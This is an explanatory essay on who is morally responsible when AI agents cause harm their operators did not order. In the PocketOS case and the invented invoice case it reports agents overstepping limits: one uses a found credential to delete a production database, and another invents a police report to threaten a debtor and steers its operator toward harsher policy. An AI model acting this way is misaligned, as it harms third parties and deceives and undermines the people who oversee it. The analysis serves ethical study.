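# Moral responsibility for AI tools that their users cannot fully control

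## What does it take to be morally responsible for something?

A person is morally responsible for something they did, failed to do or brought about when others could fittingly praise or blame them for it. Philosophers have mostly discussed moral responsibility for people who act with their own hands or through simple tools. AI agents, which are AI systems that receive a goal and then choose and carry out the steps towards it, are a less familiar case. An agent's operator is the person who gives it the task and sets it going, whether or not they own it or built it. Sometimes an agent does harm that its operator neither ordered nor could have stopped. Is the operator morally responsible for that harm?

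One old answer is that whoever owns or uses a tool is responsible for what it does. One objection is that perhaps nobody can be responsible for what they cannot control. Another is that a person whom others have pushed or steered may not be acting of their own will. Assessing either objection requires some distinctions that people usually don't make in everyday speech.

### The senses of "responsible"

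The word "responsible" can describe at least five different relations between a person and a harm. Many modern classifications of these senses go back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapt Hart's list to AI and warn that people sometimes blur the senses on purpose, to escape blame or to leave it with a scapegoat.

Causing a harm is the weakest form of responsibility for it and does not always warrant blame. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, describe a scientist carrying a glass tube of poison through a laboratory. A fly gets in her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and colleagues die. She caused the deaths, but it would be odd to condemn her for them. Porter and colleagues count a person's conduct as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that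 together were enough for the outcome. By that test, one accident can have many human causes, from the designer of a machine to the person at its controls.

Blameworthiness means being a fitting target of blame for a wrong or a harm. Lauwaert and Oimann change their story so that the scientist belongs to a terrorist group and drops the tube deliberately, which makes the scientist blameworthy. People can also be blameworthy for things that are not legal matters, such as skipping a dying friend's last birthday out of laziness.

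Answerability means owing others an explanation or justification, whether or not one is to blame. A paramedic who smashes a car window to reach an unconscious driver owes the car's owner an explanation, even though that explanation clears her of blame. Writers divide these concepts differently. Porter and colleagues put the demand for reasons under "attributability", which means being the author of an act, and use "accountability" only for being open to blame and punishment. The philosopher David Shoemaker, whose scheme appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, ties answerability more narrowly to the value judgements behind a person's actions.

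Liability means owing compensation or a penalty under a rule, and the rule may not require fault. If a delivery driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist, a court can make the driver's employer pay, even if the employer hired and trained the driver with care.

A duty to prevent harm is forward-looking. The laboratory scientist has a duty to check her tubes for cracks even when no tube breaks and there is nothing to blame anyone for. Because people also call this duty "a responsibility", they may wrongly infer that whatever goes wrong is her fault. Porter and colleagues find that inference in UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which holds that ethical responsibility and liability should always be attributable to people according to their role in a system's life cycle. They object that a system can do harm without any of those people having done anything wrong.

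### Control and knowledge

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually set two conditions for being morally responsible for an act, which are both necessary and together sufficient. The control condition requires that the person had suitable control over the act. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what could follow. A person can meet both conditions while doing something good or harmless, so blame requires more. Porter and colleagues add that the person must have fallen short of a duty, or of the care that others could reasonably expect.

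Each condition has a familiar excuse. In *The Truth about Tracing*, Fischer and Tognazzini (2009) give the example of Kevin, whose kleptomania is so severe that he literally cannot resist stealing. Kevin can say that he couldn't help it. His friend Dan spoils a surprise by chatting to Kevin about the party their friends are planning. Dan can say that he didn't know it was a surprise and had no way of knowing, because nobody had told him.

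Philosophers have long disagreed about what kind of control moral responsibility requires. Some require that the person could have done otherwise, others only that the person acted freely. For machines, the distinction between a person's influence over the outcome and their freedom in choosing what to do matters more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts share, and these treat influence and freedom separately. A person can have one without the other. Someone who freely rolls a boulder off a hilltop can't control where it goes after the first few yards, and an operator whose AI agent runs off course is in a similar position. A bank clerk who opens a safe at gunpoint has full control of the safe but hardly any freedom, which is closer to the position of an operator acting under orders.

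The knowledge condition includes the words "should have known" because ignorance can be a person's own fault. In one standard example, John, who works at a gym, presses a button on the wall that starts a treadmill. Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. If John mistook the button for a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. But if he threw away the operating booklet unread when the gym hired him, or never looked at the warning sign above the button, he is to blame for his ignorance, and most philosophers think it excuses him only partly or not at all.

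The "knowledge" condition for moral responsibility has a slightly misleading name. The philosopher Gideon Rosen imagines a man called Dorfman who poisons his wife with arsenic he bought from a chemist notorious for selling sugar in its place. Dorfman had no good grounds for thinking the powder was arsenic, so strictly he did not know it was, but he is no less to blame for poisoning her.

Computers make the condition harder to apply. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. One operator testified that she had grown used to its cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She tended to ignore them, so she did not notice when the machine was set to overdose a patient. Should she have known? The software had errors, the testing was poor and the makers exaggerated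 its reliability. The researchers Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner analysed the accidents and concluded that it was hard to blame any single person.

### Responsibility that rests on an earlier choice

Suppose Dan gets drunk at Kevin's party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian because his reflexes are too poor to avoid the accident. He couldn't help it at that moment, but hardly anyone would accept that as an excuse. Dan had control over whether he got drunk, and everyone knows, or should know, that drinking impairs driving. His responsibility is derivative, which means he is responsible for something he could no longer control because of an earlier choice he did control. Philosophers call the step back to the earlier choice "tracing".

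Carolina Sartorio states the idea as a principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. If a person is responsible for X, X causes Y, and the person meets the knowledge condition, then the person is also responsible for Y. So having controlled an earlier act is not enough by itself. If Dan had reasonably believed that the punch he drank was free of alcohol, his responsibility could not be traced back to drinking it.

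The earlier choice need not involve drink or anything else that impairs judgment. Lauwaert and Oimann describe a driver who knows she has epilepsy, drives anyway, and injures a cyclist during a seizure, when she cannot steer. They still consider her responsible because she knew of the risk, was able to weigh it against her wish to drive, and got into the car on purpose.

Manuel Vargas, another philosopher, used the case of Jeff to ask how much the person must have foreseen. Jeff is a middle manager who lays off long-serving employees in a rude and callous way. He became a jerk on purpose, at fifteen, because he thought girls liked jerks. If he can no longer control how his character makes him act, then blaming him depends on the choice he made at fifteen, when he could hardly have foreseen that he would one day be firing people. Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that Jeff has lost control, since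 jerks can usually stop themselves from acting like jerks. But they argue that even if he has, he only needed to be able to foresee at fifteen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly, and he could have foreseen that.

Philosophers disagree about how specific a foreseeable outcome must be for someone to be responsible for it. Some, including Vargas, hold that the specific consequence must have been foreseeable. Others accept a general type of consequence, but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* notes, they then have to say how general the type may be. Foreseeing "causing something bad", for example, may or may not be enough. An operator who knows that AI agents make mistakes has foreseen something, and their responsibility for a particular mistake may depend largely on whether what they foresaw was specific enough.

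Philosophers also disagree about whether the person must have foreseen the consequence or only have been in a position to foresee it. Suppose a teacher skips her preparation without considering the risk, and then tells her class something false. She is not responsible for misleading them if responsibility requires actual foresight, but she probably is if reasonable foreseeability is enough. On the strictest view, held by Michael Zimmerman and Neil Levy among others, ignorance excuses unless it results from something the person did while consciously believing it to be wrong. Such acts are rare, so the view implies that much of our ordinary blaming is mistaken. Many philosophers take that as a reason to reject the view.

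Tiffany (2025), in *Transferred culpability and the problem of voluntary intoxication*, agrees that a person can be culpable for a later event because of what they did earlier, but denies that any culpability transfers from the earlier act to the later one. The link is that the earlier act caused the harm. On this account, Dan is still to blame for the pedestrian's injuries, and the fault lies in his drinking.

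### What the operator of an AI agent does

The operator of one of OpenAI's "dots", AI agents launched in September 2026, decides a lot but also leaves a lot open. OpenAI extended dots to its Plus subscription on 2 December, so they are no longer only for specialists. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, the operator gives the agent a goal and context, connects apps to it, and chooses what it may do on its own. The agent has its own computer and keeps working between conversations, but the operator can review its work, redirect it, and pause it at any time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that operators can also set custom rules and that the system runs a separate check before the agent acts.

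The agents wait for approval before taking some actions. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the agent finds that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The agents can also sign in to websites through a password manager (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*), and they may begin work that nobody requested. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes a case from OpenAI's launch post in which an early tester's agent found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved.

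So the operator controls the work mostly by setting the goal and the limits beforehand and looking at some of the results afterwards. The agent selects the steps in between. The operator can ask to approve more of those steps, but then she has to do more of the work herself.

OpenAI has described its dots agents in two ways that suggest different things about responsibility. A heading in *Introducing dots* calls them "an extension of you". Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, compared handing work to them to delegating to an engineer or a chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. People are fairly directly responsible for what their own arm does, but a chief of staff who sends a vicious letter takes at least some of the blame for it.

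### Whether the system itself can be to blame

Most authors hold that an AI agent cannot be morally responsible for anything. Porter and colleagues adopt this as the standard view and collect the reasons others have given for it: machines lack sentience, or consciousness, or understanding, or the capacity to act from reasons and intentions of their own. A future system might have one of these and still lack another.

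Lauwaert and Oimann start from the purpose of blame. They see no point in holding something responsible if other people's reactions cannot affect it, physically or mentally, and they think present machines cannot be affected in this way. Being able to suffer would not be enough to make something responsible. A dog feels pain and pleasure, but nobody holds it responsible for tipping over a vase with its tail. Very young children can also cause harm without being to blame for it.

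Some philosophers dissent, arguing for a notion of moral agency that isn't modelled on human beings or that certain machines do have intentions, but Porter and colleagues observe that most of them still stop short of calling a machine morally responsible. A few go further. One such view holds that machines can be responsible in a reduced sense, and that people can "sanction" them through control, training and management. Lauwaert and Oimann themselves leave open what future machines might be capable of. They imagine a scientist gradually replacing a person's cells with microchips that do exactly what the cells did, and ask whether it would still be nonsense to say that a robot might one day feel pain.

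The common assumption for now is that either a human being or an organisation is to blame for an AI agent's act, or nobody is. A case in which someone seemingly ought to be responsible but no one meets the conditions is called a responsibility gap.

### The overdue invoice

An invented case illustrates these questions. An office manager at a small firm that sells kitchen equipment to restaurants has about ninety overdue invoices. She gives an AI agent the goal of collecting them and connects it to the firm's accounts and email. She could require it to get her approval for every message, but with ninety customers to chase, she lets it write to them without asking her first. She reads the first dozen emails, finds them courteous, and turns to other work.

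On a Friday evening, the agent emails a café owner to say that the firm has reported him to the police and that he will be prosecuted unless he pays by Monday. Both claims are false, and nobody at the firm has even considered going to the police. The café owner believes the email, borrows money over the weekend at a ruinous interest rate, and pays. The office manager learns of the threat on Monday morning, when the café owner calls.

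The facts could differ in ways that seem to matter. Suppose she knew that the agent sometimes oversteps, because a month earlier it had falsely told another customer that the firm was about to repossess his ovens. She apologised to him but left the agent's permissions as they were.

Or suppose that she had no such warning, and that her employer ordered her to hand all collections over to the agent. She asked to keep writing the letters herself, but he refused, and she could not afford to lose the job.

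Or suppose that nobody gave her orders, but the agent itself persuaded her that a hard line was needed. She first asked it for polite letters. For weeks it reported that gentle reminders were failing and that these customers paid only under pressure. Eventually she changed the instruction to "be firm", and by then she thought of the policy as her own.

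## Does using or owning an AI tool make a person responsible for what it does?

On the tool model, the office manager is responsible for the threat to the café owner much as she would be for damage she did with the firm's van. She chose a tool to serve her purpose and set it going among other people.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, put this view bluntly in September 2026, after several AI companies announced that their agents had broken loose. He said that agents have no wills of their own and that "the man who wielded the hammer" should bear the consequences, as Bolt (2026) reports in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI*. He added that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool, a remark Zweifel-Keegan quotes in *A view from DC*.

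The hammer comparison works for an agent that does what someone told it to do, and Ferguson thought the companies' own logs would show that this is what usually happened. But nobody told the collections agent to invent a police report, so a version of the tool model that covers only instructed actions doesn't apply to the café owner's case.

Another weak version relies on the premise that AI systems are not agents. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, argues that being an agent means acting with forethought, intention and the ability to self-reflect, that machines cannot do this, and that AI is therefore a tool. If the model depended on that premise, every improvement in machine planning would count against it.

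On the strongest version of the view that users are responsible, an AI agent acts on goals and chooses its own steps, but this does not excuse its user. People have used dogs, horses and other things that act by themselves for thousands of years. On this view, a user is responsible for a harm if it came from a risk she knew, or should have known, she was taking by using the agent as she did, and if the risk was too great or her precautions too few. She can be responsible even if she did not order the harm and could not have stopped it once it was under way. She is not to blame for harms that are accidents.

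### Three ways to own a tool

In the claim "You own it, so you answer for it," "own" can mean holding a tool as property, directing its use, or standing behind its results as one's own. People seldom notice the difference because the same person usually does all three. When a tool is borrowed, however, one person holds it as property and another directs its use.

A woman lends her neighbour a chainsaw. He cuts down a birch, misjudges the angle, and the tree lands on another neighbour's greenhouse. The woman owns the saw, but the greenhouse's owner would be wrong to blame her, since she was indoors and had no say in which tree he cut or how. He is to blame because he directed the saw, and he would be equally to blame if he had rented it from a shop.

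Ownership can still matter indirectly. If she knew that the safety brake had failed and lent him the saw without telling him, she is to blame for an injury that the brake would have prevented. She is to blame for handing over a dangerous saw without a warning, not for owning it. Owning it gave her the power to decide who used it and in what condition, and some duties came with that power. A manager at the rental shop who owns none of the saws has the same duties.

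Now suppose the neighbour's mother, who was fifty miles away, tells the greenhouse's owner that she will see it put right. She has made herself answerable for the damage, and perhaps she now owes him a greenhouse, but nobody would say that the falling tree was her fault. What people owe when they accept responsibility for harm done by someone or something else is a separate question, which comes up again later. Blame depends mostly on who directed the use.

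Hardly anyone who uses an AI agent owns it. Users pay for access to a model that belongs to a company and runs on that company's computers or another's. If responsibility depended on ownership, users would almost never be responsible for what their agents do. But they can't escape blame just because they rent the agent, any more than a driver who crashes a rental car can escape blame because she doesn't own it.

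Ownership also fails as a basis for responsibility when no owner is left. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and does some harm years after its owner's death. They point to maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim if the owners never appear. Courts could perhaps seize an AI agent's funds in a similar way. This would address liability by compensating the victim, but it would leave nobody to blame, except perhaps the dead owner, who started the system without arranging for anyone to stop it.

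### Dogs, horses and a five percent risk

The philosopher Sebastian Köhler gives the most careful defence of the tool model in *Instrumental Robots* (2020). He starts by granting that some AI systems are agents in a minimal sense. He assumes functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system. For example, the belief that there is beer in the fridge is a state that seeing the beer typically causes, and that leads a person who wants a beer to go to the fridge. A computer program could in principle have states that play such roles.

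Köhler takes his test for agency from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. An agent has states that represent how things are and states that specify how things are to be, and it can act to close the gap between them. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, passes because it represents the position on the board, has winning as its goal, and makes moves that tend to lead to a win. The test is easy to pass. Using a similar one, Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, count even a robot vacuum cleaner as an agent, provided that people keep its limits in mind.

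A minimal agent is something that passes this test but lacks whatever moral responsibility requires. Köhler's main examples are animals and children. He does not try to settle what they lack, and he assumes without argument that present AI systems lack it too. If he is wrong about AI systems, people should think about an AI agent's misdeeds as they would about an adult human's.

He also accepts that AI systems have supervised agency, which means they pursue a goal within rules and under an authority that can stop them or take over. Many working animals fit that description. Riders use horses to get somewhere, police officers use dogs to find drugs and hold suspects, and farmers use cattle to pull ploughs. When a police dog mauls a passer-by, people ask what the handler did, and what the trainer did before that. Nobody thinks the dog's choice of whom to bite means that no person is responsible.

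According to Köhler, they can ask this because they already have norms for using minimal agents as instruments. Someone who breeds or trains a dog for police work must train it well enough for the job, give its future handler reasonable control over it, reduce the dangers, and warn buyers about those that remain. They must also make sure the dog's users know how to handle it, and check all this before selling. A trainer who skips one of these steps is responsible if the dog hurts someone as a result.

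The handler has duties too. She must not set the dog on innocent people, and she must do what she can to keep it from hurting bystanders. She must know the risks of the use she has in mind, make sure that the dog's training suits that use, and avoid treating it in ways that make it more dangerous. If she can reasonably foresee a risk and uses the dog anyway, she is responsible when someone gets hurt, provided that the risk was too high or the harm too great. (Courts have rules of their own on who pays for what an animal does, but Köhler is writing only about morality.)

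Köhler argues that much the same duties apply to the designers and users of AI systems. He expects these duties to be stricter, because designers have more control over how an AI system behaves than a breeder has over a dog, and users can assess its risks better than a handler can assess a dog's. In 2020 he was thinking mainly of driverless cars and military robots, and his claim about users is harder to believe of a general-purpose agent. A handler who has worked with one dog for years may know it much better than the office manager knew her collections agent after a dozen emails.

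Köhler's argument centres on a comparison between a dog and a machine. Suppose someone can get a job done with either a dog or an indeterministic machine, whose behaviour is partly a matter of chance, and each has a five percent chance of injuring an innocent bystander. Köhler sees no moral difference between the two choices that could affect how responsible the user is. Only the dog is an agent, but the user exposes the bystander to the same risk either way. If the dog's agency makes no difference to the user's responsibility, the same kind of agency in an AI system should make none either.

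Köhler says he lacks the space to argue for this properly, so his case depends on whether readers share his reaction to the example, and it is hard not to. But the example is persuasive partly because both users know in advance that the risk is five percent and what sort of harm to expect. Nobody told the office manager how likely her agent was to threaten a customer with prosecution, and she might not have considered that it could. So the comparison supports the claim that agency makes no difference in itself, but agency could still matter by making it harder for the user to tell what she is risking. The next section takes up this objection from unpredictability.

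Another difficulty is luck. If twenty handlers each take a five percent risk of hurting a bystander, one bystander will be hurt on average, and the unlucky handler will have done the same thing as the other nineteen. The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin make this point about automated cars. They think it unfair to single out the user whose car happens to hit someone, and would have all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance. A defender of the tool model can reply that all twenty handlers were equally reckless, but only one is responsible for an injury. Whether that handler deserves more blame is a general question about moral luck, which would also arise if all twenty had been throwing hammers.

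### Partner or instrument

Köhler's paper is a reply to Sven Nyholm, who reaches a similar verdict through a different argument. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) thinks that the machines act together with the people who set their goals and supervise them, and that the supervising person is the responsible partner. He thinks people who worry about responsibility gaps have pictured the machines as acting alone.

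Nyholm reaches this conclusion by sorting agents according to what they can do. The simplest pursue goals in a limited setting. More advanced ones also follow rules, and some of those act under an authority that can intervene. A fully responsible agent can also understand criticism of its conduct and either change its behavior or defend it with reasons. An automated car drives to a destination, obeys the traffic rules and yields control to a person, but it can't discuss whether it should have overtaken another car.

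Nyholm uses the similar case of a small child to distinguish acting alone from acting together. A child who plays with its toys while a parent watches is acting alone, because playing was its own idea. If the parent tells the child to rake the leaves and checks that it does so properly, Nyholm says that they are gardening together, even if the child does most of the raking. A car resembles the child who rakes, because it never decides for itself to go to the grocery store.

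Nyholm then imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The robbery was the adult's idea. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would give orders if necessary. The two are agents acting together, but clearly only the adult is to blame. He says the same of a person who rides in a self-driving car, watches how it drives and would take over if needed, and of commanding officers who set a military robot's goals and will stop using it if it serves them badly.

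TheOK supervisor of a machine may be someone other than the person closest to it. In February 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California, and Google accepted "some responsibility". That May, a man died when his Tesla, in autopilot mode, collided with a truck, and Tesla insisted that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm treats neither statement as the general rule and proposes asking who is supervising the car, who can start or stop it, whose driving preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands at least roughly how it works. He adds that ownership and people's roles also matter, because not every responsibility depends on direct control. When a carmaker keeps updating a car that someone else has bought, the company determines how the car achieves the goal the traveller sets. Nyholm leaves open how to divide responsibility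 between them.

Köhler agrees with Nyholm about who is responsible in these cases, but he denies that the person and the car are doing anything together. Two friends who go for a walk together differ from two strangers who happen to walk side by side, and philosophers generally attribute the difference to the friends' shared intention. Köhler goes through the main theories of what sharing an intention requires, looking for one under which a car could share an intention with a person.

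Margaret Gilbert's theory of shared intention does not help Nyholm. Gilbert holds that people who share an intention are committed to doing their parts, so each has standing to complain if the other doesn't. Only something with the capacities of a moral agent can have such obligations. John Searle's theory doesn't help Nyholm either, because Searle takes "we intend" to be a basic biological phenomenon, which rules out computers.

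Michael Bratman's account requires less. It says two people intend to take a walk together if each intends that they walk, each intends to do it because of the other's intention and in a way that lets their detailed plans fit together, and all of this is common knowledge. Köhler objects that a self-driving car can do its job without any of this. The passenger intends to use the car to get home and the car has the destination as its goal, but neither needs to intend that they drive home together. Scott Shapiro has extended Bratman's account to groups in which one member gives the orders, but his version still starts from a shared activity, so it doesn't cover the car either.

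Köhler allows that some AI system might one day meet Bratman's conditions. The agents of 2026 can ask questions about a task and revise their plans when the user changes hers, so they come closer than any car did to having plans that fit together with a person's. Critics whom Margaryan quotes would still refuse to call this collaboration, because they think collaborators must have similar status, including comparable capacities for intention and responsibility. That seems too strict, since children and adults garden together. At the other extreme, Kropp and Renner, in *Automation, Co-Agency and Responsibility*, treat agency in automated healthcare as emerging from the interplay of staff, patients and machines. That may well describe how a hospital works, but someone still has to determine whose job it was to check the machine.

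It hardly matters which of the two is right in the bank robbery. Köhler thinks the adult is to blame because he uses the child as an instrument, and he observes that Nyholm's questions about cars are the ones we would ask about an instrument that had gone wrong. The choice matters more when the system does something nobody wanted. If two people act together, their shared plan explains why each may have to answer for what the other does in carrying it out. But if the child had set fire to the bank on the way out, the shared plan to rob it would not by itself make the adult responsible for the fire. We would have to ask whether he should have expected something like that from an armed child, which is a question about risk and care. Köhler's account fits the cases discussed here better because they involve harms the operator never ordered.

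### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage their bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, it was using a coding agent in its staging environment, a separate copy of the system meant for testing. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The next day, the company's founder, Jer Crane, published a long account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

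The agent was doing a routine task when it ran into credentials that did not match. It set about fixing the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. This required an access token, which works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Someone at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it turned out to work for everything else too, including deleting volumes. The agent sent a single command. Railway's system did not require confirmation, and in nine seconds the live database was gone, along with the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

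The most recent copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Railway, which keeps further backups off site, eventually restored the data. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team did so 30 minutes after contacting Crane, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

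Crane, Cooper and people online placed the blame differently. Crane described the incident as a failure by Cursor and Railway, and TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that he blamed the systems around the model more than the model's decision. Cooper said that someone had given a "rogue customer AI" a token with full permissions, though he also said that Railway had since fixed the outdated command the AI used. Many people online blamed Crane, and Baba Aissa (2026) took the headline *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("it's entirely this guy's fault") from that reaction.

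Crane also asked the agent why it had carried out the deletion. It listed ways it had broken its rules, including guessing that the deletion would affect only the staging copy and running a destructive command that nobody had requested. Crane calls this a confession and presents it as "the agent on the record", but if the agent is a minimal agent, it has nothing to confess. A language model will generally write an explanation when asked for one, and the text is at best a clue to what went wrong.

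PocketOS did well in some ways by the standards that Köhler sets for a dog handler. Crane says that the company paid for the most capable model on offer, wrote explicit safety rules into the project, and had the agent working on the test system. A handler who buys a well-trained dog from a reputable kennel and keeps it on the practice field has done much of what people could ask of her.

However, the company had stored a powerful token in a file that the agent could read. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* partly attributes the loss to a decision to give the agent access to the live system. By Crane's account, nobody made that decision. He says the company would never have stored the token there had it known what the token could do. He also didn't know that the backups were in the same volume as the data, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*,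 although Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

Crane may not have known the risk, but as in section one's gym example, the question is whether he should have. Nine months earlier, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reported that an AI agent made by the company Replit had deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Crane himself lists earlier incidents with Cursor, including one from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent went on to run more commands. He seems to have collected these as evidence against Cursor, and may have learned of some only afterwards, but they also bear on whether he should have known the risk. By April 2026, a founder who relied on coding agents could have found out that they sometimes destroy things against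 instructions, even if he could not have guessed how it would happen to him.

So PocketOS probably bears some responsibility towards its customers, because it left the token within reach and had no recent backup that it could restore by itself. Calling it "entirely" responsible is too strong. On Köhler's account, the people who supply an instrument must give its users reasonable control and warn them of the dangers, and Crane has a case that neither Cursor nor Railway did enough of this. Crane still took responsibility for dealing with the results, while maintaining that the failure was someone else's. He spent that Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

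### Whether anyone was supervising

Nyholm and Köhler both assumed that a person could step in, but nobody at PocketOS could have done much in nine seconds. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a similar case from September 2026, in which an agent running on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Someone watching the screen might have stopped it partway through, but would have lost several hundred files for every second they took to react.

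Besides speed, another problem is that people use such agents so that they don't have to watch them. Chai and Railton point out that a driverless taxi would be useless if the rider had to specify every turn, and they accept that giving the system more autonomy leaves people with less control. An operator who has the right to pause an agent but is in another room doing other work can do little to supervise it.

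The rules are also weaker than they were in Nyholm's examples. He was writing about cars whose makers had programmed them to follow traffic rules strictly. The safety rules at PocketOS were written instructions that the model was meant to obey, and Crane concluded from his experience that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing". A police dog's body limits the harm it can do, but an agent can do whatever its access allows, including access that nobody remembers leaving available. The PocketOS agent did something much like this when it came across a credential and used it.

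Defenders of the tool model can answer that an operator can supervise a tool without watching it. An owner who is asleep still controls her guard dog with a fence, and an operator can likewise set up permissions, approval steps and backups beforehand. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, points out that the PocketOS agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access people had given it. Railway's response supports the point. It changed the command the agent had used so that deletions now take effect only after a delay, which gives a person time to step in.

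The defenders can point to another animal example, the cats that keep down pests, which Köhler lists among the minimal agents that people use as instruments. Nobody supervises these cats or can instruct them how to hunt. If a farmer can still be responsible for letting one loose next to a neighbour's aviary, then the dog handler's responsibility doesn't depend on constant oversight either.

A more radical reply is to give up supervised agency altogether. Köhler and Nyholm disagree here, though both think that someone who knowingly uses a dangerous randomising machine is responsible for the harm it does, even though she can neither predict nor control it. Nyholm believes that a machine with significant agency of its own could be different. He limits his account to systems that people can control, stop or update, and admits that there might be real responsibility gaps for other systems. If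 nobody could control, stop or update the PocketOS agent during those nine seconds, his account doesn't clearly apply to it.

Köhler also presents his conclusion as one about supervised agents, but his best argument applies to unsupervised ones too. The indeterministic machine with the five percent risk has no supervisor once it is running. If losing control of the machine doesn't excuse its user, it is hard to see why losing control of an agent would. Anyone who disagrees has to explain why agency makes a difference, given that the agent can't take any of the blame itself. The most promising answer is that the user of an agent knows less about what might happen, but that is a reason to look at what she knew rather than to excuse her automatically.

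The reply does change what the operator is directly responsible for, which is her choice to deploy an agent with a certain amount of access and a certain amount of checking. The agent deleted the database or wrote the threat, so if she is responsible for that harm, she is responsible derivatively, through her choice. If the agent in the invoice case had already lied to one customer about repossessing his ovens, the choice looks bad. She resembles a handler who has seen her dog snap at someone and still lets it off the lead in the park. In the original version, she had seen a dozen courteous emails and had no warning. Whether she is to blame for the threat then depends on whether a person in her position should have seen that a system that could write those emails might also invent a prosecution.

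## If no one could control or predict the act, is anyone responsible?

Suppose that nobody in the office manager's position could have expected her collections agent to invent a police report. She couldn't have stopped the email either, because it went out on a Friday evening, after she had stopped looking. She seems to have an excuse under both the control condition and the knowledge condition. The company that made the agent may have similar excuses, and the agent can't be to blame for anything because it is a minimal agent. It looks as if nobody is responsible for what happened to the café owner, a conclusion many people find hard to accept.

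Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*. He started from how people divide responsibility for ordinary machines. If a machine works as its maker specified, the user is responsible for the results, and if it doesn't, the maker is. Someone who burns down his house with a candle has himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, he can blame the manufacturer. Matthias thinks this division is fair because it assigns responsibility to whoever has control. The maker hands control to the user by giving her an operating manual that describes how the machine will respond to what she does.

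Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning while it works. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that films each stretch of ground, records how hard it was to cross, and avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. One day it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sensible, that she implemented it correctly, and that the rover acted on what it had learned on Mars. The mistake is not necessarily a defect either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, and its designers have to allow them.

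*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) considers a much nastier case. A drone run by an advanced AI system bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system has reasons for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and it has not misidentified them. If a human pilot had done this, a court would try him for a war crime.

Sparrow considers blaming the programmers, the commanding officer, and the drone itself, and rejects all three. The programmers may have warned the army that the drone could attack the wrong people, and an autonomous system can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The officer's orders influenced the drone but did not determine what it did. The drone is not a fit target for punishment unless it can suffer in a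 way that would move people to pity or remorse if it turned out to be innocent.

The argument has four premises:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over it, which includes being able to foresee it.
2. Nobody has enough control over what a sufficiently autonomous machine does.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. Somebody ought to be responsible for harms of this kind.

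The first three claims imply that nobody is responsible, and the last makes that a responsibility gap rather than just a fact. Matthias responds that society can't do without learning machines and will have to change its moral practice and laws. Sparrow responds that armies must not use autonomous weapons, because a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it.

Most of their critics accept that responsibility requires control and that today's machines can't be to blame. They argue either that someone does have enough control or that no one has to be responsible.

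### Choosing to run the system

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that someone does have enough control. In his version of the case, a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it mistakes surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets. On his definition, a person controls whether something happens if she could give an order such that it would happen if she gave the order and would not happen if she didn't. Both conditions must hold in all relevantly similar situations, not only the actual one.

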